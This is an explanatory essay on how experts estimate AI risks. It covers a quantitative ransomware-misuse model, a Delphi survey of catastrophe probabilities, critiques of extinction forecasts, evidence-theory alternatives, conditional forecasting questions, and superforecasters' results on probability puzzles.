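Second estimates usually bring a group closer together, which can look like progress even when accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose three experts put a risk at 10%, 20% and 60%, for an average of 30%. If each moves halfway to the average, their estimates become 20%, 25% and 45%. The spread has halved, but the average is still 30%. The average improves only if the people furthest from the truth move the most. If the true figure is 20% and only the third expert moves, from 60% to 45%, the average falls to 25%. A second round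 therefore helps when the people who know least recognize this and defer to the others, but does harm when the best-informed person defers to a mistaken majority.

### A ransomware attack in ten parameters

In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, published one of the most detailed attempts to apply such a protocol to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack.

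In one of the nine, a capable criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company, encrypts its data, and threatens to publish the data unless the company pays. The model calculates the expected damage per year from four factors:

$$\text{damage per year} = \text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

In an example with invented numbers, 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success to 7.5%, the damage would triple. An attack succeeds only if every step in it does, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a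 public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

The team first estimated each parameter for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. It drew on incident reports and security statistics, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the numbers. One parameter is "execution", the chance that attackers who have got in can run their own code on the victim's machines. The team put the most likely value at 50%, with an interval from 20% to 90%. It reasoned that small companies rarely restrict which programs can run, and that attackers can switch techniques if one fails. It also warned that the source material was weak.

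The team gave an expert twelve probabilities to check whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It had falsified three of them and given false reasons for each. The team warned him that the scenario might contain false values.

| Step | Team's estimate (interval) | False estimate (interval) | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | A little high; perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
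| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collecting data to steal | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. The evidence for this is thin. They tested one reviewer, who knew to look for false numbers, and the published log covers only those three estimates, so it doesn't show whether he would also have called genuine ones too high. The false 85% may also have pulled his own suggestion of 60% upward, an error that private first estimates should prevent. Even full agreement between the reviewer and the team wouldn't show that either was right.

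An error in the probability of one step changes the result by the same proportion. Changing the estimate for execution from 50% to 85% would raise the expected damage by 70%. Small errors also compound if they go in the same direction. If five steps each have an 80% chance of success, the attack has a 33% chance of succeeding, but an expert who estimates 90% for each step would put that chance at 59%.

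The benefit of splitting up the problem is therefore uncertain. In the experiment by Wright and his colleagues described earlier, probabilities built from simple components matched outcomes no better than people's direct guesses. Murray and colleagues accept that splitting has drawbacks as well as benefits. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show which step limits the attacker. But the model can leave out routes that an expert's overall judgment would have covered, and experts may imagine different methods when they answer the same narrow question.

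### How nine experts estimated the effect of AI

To estimate how AI changes the parameters, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, using the IDEA protocol. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts.

The team tied each question to a task from a standard test of AI hacking skills. It asked the experts to imagine a model for which this was the hardest task it could solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts estimated, for example, how often criminals with full access to that model would succeed at execution. With ten parameters and five tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and written reasons, and review them after the discussion. To save work, the team skipped parameters that were already at 85% or more without AI, such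 as collecting data, which was at 90%.

Few security specialists have practiced stating probabilities, so the procedure includes guidance on forecasting, carefully worded questions and simple calibration exercises. Superforecasters ran the online workshop and questioned the experts' reasoning. The exercises serve only as training, and every expert's judgment gets equal weight. Cooke's method would have used a calibration test to set those weights.

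A computer combined the answers by repeatedly choosing one expert at random, drawing a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculating the damage. Keeping each expert's answers together changes the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, and another expects 10 costing $100,000 each. Their totals are $100 million and $1 million, which average $50.5 million. Averaging each parameter first would give 55 attacks at $550,000 each, or about $30 million.

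Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with the estimates, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the rest of the group's. An expert who knows that colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues suggest that some experts adjusted their ranges appropriately, while others may have been consistently over- or underconfident. But an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong, and knows why, would do badly on this measure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth.

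Some answers also suggest that the protocol didn't prevent simple mistakes. One expert gave a value for an AI-assisted attack that was only a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. A minority of very high values pulled the average of the combined estimate of total damage above the middle half of the simulated results. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now. They published the numbers mainly so that other experts could find the particular estimates they dispute.

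### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a much larger panel and broader questions. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries through invitations, recommendations from other participants, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part.

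The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons. About 79% completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and experts estimated the severity of only the risks they claimed expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or rights. They did this for a "business as usual" future and for one in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average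 severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

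Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The intervals in the table show how much the panel's average might change with another sample of similar experts. They don't measure how close that average is to the truth, because an error that most AI risk specialists share would remain however many of them took part.

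Saeri and colleagues admit that their experts are "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most generalist forecasters lack, and they accept that this choice may make the probabilities less well calibrated. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues say the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose check, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

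The scale caused further problems. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. But they left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. They also concede that the examples may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who gave a risk 20% could therefore have had very different events in mind.

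The ranking of the risks also depended on how the researchers asked. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but 20th when people with relevant expertise rated its severity.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent, because catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But one AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic. With 18 risks at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more, that number is at least 2.1 by September 2030 under business as usual.

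This makes the study partly testable, if someone decides in advance how to attribute a loss or a death to AI and to a particular risk. If nothing catastrophic happens, that will count against the panel's estimates, but not decisively, because correlated risks could all fail to occur together and the world may take more precautions than the business-as-usual scenario assumes. Three Delphi rounds can't replace comparing the estimates with what happens. The study also had no comparison group that answered only once, so it can't show whether the later rounds improved the estimates.

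### Scarce experts and missing outcomes

Both projects needed people who understand AI as well as the field in which it might do harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI. Participants said that people with both kinds of knowledge are rare but necessary for meaningful estimates. They thought generalist forecasters could possibly substitute for such people in part, but doubted that this would work for highly technical questions, such as how much a certain AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

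A protocol can't supply information that no one on the panel has. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts rely on expert judgment partly because existing tests of AI systems don't measure what a risk model needs. For example, a test may show that an AI system can find a software flaw, but not how often criminals would use it for that or how defenders would respond. They add that experts struggle to give informed estimates without any data to start from. If they are right, a better experiment might improve an estimate more than another round of discussion would.

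Jackson and colleagues also point out that no one can validate a risk model without comparing it with outcomes, yet these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, estimates of the damage vary widely, and incident records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use it, researchers will find it harder to learn what attacks look like without it, and so harder to tell how much AI adds.

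The workshop produced some partial remedies. An analyst can vary each input to see how much it affects the answer. If the result barely changes when the chance of execution goes from 20% to 90%, it hardly matters who estimated it. Several teams can also build separate models and compare them. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, and this may be enough for a decision. Neither check can detect an error that all the models share. Most current models, for instance, treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably good at hiding it too. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related in this way, which is too many for a small panel to estimate well.

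Uplift trials compare novices with and without access to an AI model. They come closer to a test because they can show whether a panel's estimate for one step was accurate. Murray and colleagues say they hope to register predictions of the results in advance. A series of trials with such predictions would give the panel something like a track record, but only for the steps that researchers can safely test.

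### What official rules ask of the people who estimate risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls on developers who sign it to model and estimate "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that these models might cause. The measure on risk modeling calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. They find the same lack of detail in California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and in the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The phrase "state of the art" doesn't settle whether the people who supply the probabilities must show that they are calibrated, so a developer could argue that a panel of well-qualified specialists is enough,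 and a regulator could disagree.

AI developers' safety frameworks, as Murray and colleagues described them in late 2025, set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, and list the safeguards a developer must add once a model crosses one. Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that judgment needn't include a probability of harm, so there may be no estimate to score for calibration.

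Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose a stricter system in which developers would have to model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They also recommend structured elicitation "with calibration". If regulators used such limits to decide whether a company could release an AI model, overconfident experts could make a dangerous one appear to fall below the limit. An auditor who checked only that the company had followed the protocol would probably miss this. To detect it, the auditor would also need the experts' scores on questions with known answers.

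## The view that no one has shown competence on unprecedented AI catastrophe

An auditor can ask for an expert's scores on questions about fraud counts or hacking tests, but no expert has a score on human extinction. Some researchers conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of that risk, however good the forecaster's record or the procedure. The best-known version of this argument is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), which calls forecasts of extinction from AI "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They argue that no one has yet given a skeptic good reason to accept a particular number, though they accept that a unique event can have a probability and don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work.

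### Past cases, theory and track records

Most risk estimates start from a base rate, such as how often similar drivers have had accidents. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that the difference from other forecasts is one of degree, since choosing a comparison always takes some judgment. Tetlock, for example, could treat a Greek exit from the eurozone as one more failed negotiation or as one more withdrawal from an international agreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit would be.

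A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the brain's. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a text that takes the danger seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

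That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't make the claim more believable, because forecasting elections is too unlike forecasting aliens. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are for trusting intuition, but this objection also applies to forecasters who reason slowly and carefully.

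*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a difficulty that more data might not remove. Assigning probabilities to a set of events requires describing them and telling them apart, and there may be routes to an AI catastrophe that nobody has thought of. An analyst can add a category for "everything else" but has little basis for deciding what probability to give it.

### What a government owes to people who reject the estimate

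Narayanan and Kapoor hold public policy to a higher standard than private judgment. A tipster can give odds on the Kentucky Derby without explaining them, because anyone who disagrees can ignore the odds, but a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

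Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. It would mainly hurt the companies and researchers who benefit from open models. If they asked why the government put the risk at 10% and not 0.01%, the government could only say that certain forecasters had reached that number after thinking hard. Experts and superforecasters debated the risk for months in a 2022 tournament, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 100 or more.

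Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons the estimates might be too low but set those reasons aside, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

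One of their arguments for bias is weak. They say that a forecaster who is unsure between several values has an incentive to report the high end, because scoring rules reward reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million would report about 0.5%. But by the ordinary rules of probability, 0.5% is that person's probability, and it is the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

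The argument about legitimacy is stronger, though it may apply in both directions. People who never agreed to live with a dangerous technology could also reasonably reject a developer's assurance that the risk is negligible. If nobody can justify an estimate of the risk, it's not obvious why the people exposed to it should bear the burden of proof. The principle is also mainly about coercion, so it gives much less reason to object when a government pays for safety research or prepares for emergencies.

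### Why 331 quiet events are needed, and why extinction can't supply them

Suppose Iris gives each of many independent events a 1% chance, and Jonas gives each of them 0.1%. Every time an event fails to happen, the record shifts slightly in Jonas's favor, because he gave that result a probability of 99.9% and she gave it 99%. After $n$ events with no occurrence, the record favors Jonas by a factor of

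$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n$$

This reaches 20 when

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} \approx 331$$

The chance that none of the 331 events occurs is about 72% on Jonas's estimate and about 3.6% on Iris's. If one did occur, the odds in his favor would fall from 20 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Smaller risks need longer records. Favoring an estimate of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by 20 to 1 would take about 3,300 events, none of which occurred.

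No record like this can exist for extinction, because there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to count the first occurrence. If Iris and Jonas were estimating the risk per century, they would need 33,000 uneventful years, and the AI of one century would hardly be comparable to that of the next. Past centuries don't help either, because they had no advanced AI.

One could instead test Iris and Jonas on hundreds of rare events that people would survive, such as an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a whole country within a year. This could show whether Iris tends to exaggerate small probabilities. But as with calibration questions about AI, the events wouldn't be independent, and the results might not carry over to extinction.

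Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment that makes the problem look even harder. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows these probabilities too but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecasters predict different sets of events. For a 95% chance that F gets the better score, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score.

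These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and most of the noise would cancel. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern risks below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". A tester could detect it for kinds of risk with thousands of cases, such as rare equipment failures, but not for extinction.

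### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that a single probability is a poor way to express what people know about AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes keeping the numbers but separating randomness from ignorance. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but readers are also ignorant of what is on the other three sides.

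Someone who has to give a probability for a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. Lohn adds two other quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, which is 1/6 here because only one of the six sides is known to have a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures the viewer's ignorance.

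For AI risk, Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, plausibility is $C+I$, and the corresponding probability is $C/(C+N)$. Two experts with very different opinions could both have a probability of 25%. One with no ignorance would have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. Another, with almost no evidence either way, could have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives catastrophe a plausibility of 0.997.

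Lohn illustrates the method with two invented experts, who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates. Their shared ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, which leaves a combined belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

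If the remainder means certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

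Lohn also tries an intermediate case, in which the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable. This turns the second pair of triplets into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
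| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opening statements produce a belief from 3% to 32% and a plausibility from 4% to 100%, depending on the analyst's choices. A single probability would have hidden these choices, which is a point in Lohn's favor. But a policymaker who hears only "belief 0.32, plausibility 1" won't see them either.

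Dempster's rule also gives a strange result in the second row, where the combined figure is lower than either expert's. That makes sense if one starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe, because both experts' answers then count as evidence against it. If each expert instead started at 1%, and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so neither calculation suits them. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

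Lohn acknowledges that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure, and that they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. He aims for clearer communication and doesn't claim that the new numbers would be more accurate. He asks policymakers only to add two questions to the usual one about probability: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? That seems an easy improvement, but it doesn't help to identify good judges, because hardly any outcome could count against an expert who answers [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

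### Decisions imply probabilities

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within a month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She points out that they make probability claims themselves. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, and she asks which range. A word like "negligible" is also an estimate, though vaguer than a number.

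The same applies to a government that refuses to state a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected benefit is $5 trillion times the probability of the disaster, which exceeds the measure's cost if that probability is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure as poor value is acting as if the probability were lower than that.

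This reply has limits. A decision implies only a bound on the probability, since a government that rejects the measure could believe the probability is 0.19% or one in a billion. A government could also refuse because it thinks it has no right to impose the measure, which implies no probability at all. The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that quantifying the loss from extinction requires explicit value judgments. If someone treats that loss as almost infinite, the threshold falls to almost zero and any invented probability will justify any expense, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

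An implied probability can be as baseless as a stated one. Hickman shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but that doesn't mean anyone judges it well.

### Ranges and comparisons

A range can be defensible where a single figure isn't. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities. An evaluator using them might say that the chance of a model giving inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, instead of saying it is 40%. For the $10 billion measure, a range of 1% to 10% would settle the decision, because all of it is above 0.2%. A range of 0.01% to 10% wouldn't, but it would show that the decision depends on where in that range the true probability is. Ranges are harder to test than single figures, though, because an expert who says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong.

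Comparisons may need even less. People who disagree about the total risk may still agree on which of two safeguards would reduce it more, as with the separate risk models described earlier.

Comparisons also avoid a problem that one reader raised in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, and developers try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want that, so there is no clear "no precautions" case for a single probability to describe. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which can't be learned from an estimate of the total risk.

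Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with many risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Another reader objected that the risk could also be high, so the policies should help in that case too. That requirement is harder to meet, because a modest reporting rule might be worthwhile if the risk is 0.01% but far too weak if it is 10%.

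### Tying extinction to questions that people can answer sooner

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's performance on tests or its effects on the economy, because skill at these can be checked. Hickman thinks such events can also inform estimates of extinction risk. She imagines a skeptic who puts that risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, while the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the skeptic's estimate of extinction risk would rise to one in a thousand, and the worried person's would rise only to 10.2%.

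The idea is sound, but the skeptic's numbers contradict each other, an easy mistake to make with conditional forecasts, even for people who work on forecasting. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance of extinction if it happens already imply a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the skeptic's total of one in a million. To be consistent with that total, the estimate after an attack could be at most one in 10,000.

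The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, looked systematically for nearer-term questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. They asked each person which events over the coming decades would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions.

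Eight forecasters then judged the questions. Seven were official superforecasters and the eighth had a comparable record. After a round of about a minute per question, they spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. They gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did.

The researchers used these answers to measure how informative each question was. Write $U$ for extinction and $c$ for the nearer event. The value of information is the average change that the forecaster expects the answer to make:

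$$VOI = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not }c),P(U)\big)$$

The size of a change from probability $b$ to probability $a$ is

$$D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

A question scores well only if its answer would change the forecaster's estimate a lot and neither answer is almost certain. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by the highest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning whether extinction happens. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question should remove.

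One forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The formula gives 0.00198, out of a maximum of 0.00791, so learning the answer should remove 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

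For comparison, the forecasters also judged ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table shows the three best questions from the interviews and the two best from the platforms.

| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
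| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or other essentials | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |

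Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but with so few forecasters this could have been chance. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method, because questions become popular for reasons other than how informative they are about extinction.

With eight forecasters, one person can dominate an average. The 3.55% average for the question about people shut out of essentials came mainly from one forecaster, whose answers gave 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. The leading question's result also depended on one forecaster's strong opinion, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. A separate group of 11 worried experts favored different questions. The one they found most informative, on whether aligned human-level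 AI will exist by 2070, removed almost 15% of their uncertainty but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'.

McCaslin and colleagues report that many forecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their overall estimates, the same mistake as in Hickman's example. The estimates weren't very stable either. Between the main survey in 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to events in AI or have thought harder about the scenarios.

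Even the best question should remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The measure also depends entirely on what forecasters expect to believe, so a question could score highly because someone wrongly thinks an event is a strong sign of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once answers start to arrive in 2030, to see whether they revise their estimates as they said they would. Doing so would show that they understood their own reasoning and applied it consistently, but their revised probability of extinction could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

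## Whether risk judgment is separate from intelligence, and whether it leads to better decisions

An organization that can't directly test anyone's judgment of AI catastrophe may still want to consult people who judge other risks well. If judging risks well takes only intelligence and knowledge of the subject, an IQ test and a list of qualifications would be enough to find them. A test of risk judgment is only worth giving if it measures something beyond those two things.

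Three findings would suggest that risk judgment is a skill distinct from intelligence. People who do well on one task involving probabilities should also do well on others that look different. Their advantage should last for years. And their scores should predict results, such as accurate forecasts or fewer serious mistakes, even after researchers control for intelligence and knowledge. The first two findings aren't enough, because intelligence would produce both. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, and to keep doing well over time.

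The tournaments alone can't show whether risk judgment is separate from intelligence. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the more accurate forecasters were better at inductive and numerical reasoning, more open-minded, and better informed about politics, and any of these could explain their accuracy.

### Superforecasters on unfamiliar tasks

Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters are also better at judgment tasks that don't involve forecasting. In two online surveys six months apart, they compared superforecasters with regular forecasters from the same tournaments, who had worked alone and received no training in probability, and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

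One task tested consistency and discrimination, the two properties that Weiss and Shanteau combined in their index. People imagined reading an intelligence report that said, for example, that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal by the end of 2014. They gave the probability they thought the phrase meant, and the lowest and highest plausible values. A consistent reader should give "likely" about the same probability for every event. Superforecasters were no more consistent than the others, but they gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Superforecasters also gave probabilities that were further apart for "almost impossible" and "almost certain".

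It's debatable whether either difference shows better judgment. Readers disagree widely about what these phrases mean, so someone who gives a narrow range may be overconfident about what the writer intended. Mellers and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that better judges would put the most extreme phrases further apart, but concede there is little basis for expecting this of milder phrases such as "doubtful" and "possible".

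The coherence problems have correct answers, so they are stronger evidence. In one, people had to decide whether the Red Team or the Blue Team had sent a coded message. They knew which cipher and radio frequency the sender had used, and could look up two of four facts, such as how often Red used that cipher. Knowing that Red used it 90% of the time doesn't help identify the sender without knowing how often Blue did, so the right choice was to look up the same feature for both teams.

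In another problem, a patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and people chose between two tests. Many preferred the test that was more likely to confirm the more probable disease. A doctor who treats whichever disease is more probable after the test will be right 88% of the time with that test and 90% of the time with the other. A third problem offered a scan whose result could not change the treatment, so there was no reason to do it.

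The remaining five problems required Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The best-known concerns breast cancer screening. Of women aged 40 who are screened, 1% have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer will test positive, but so will about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. People who ignore the 1% base rate give answers much closer to 80%.

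| Problem | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the same feature for both teams | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a scan that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
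| Two cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

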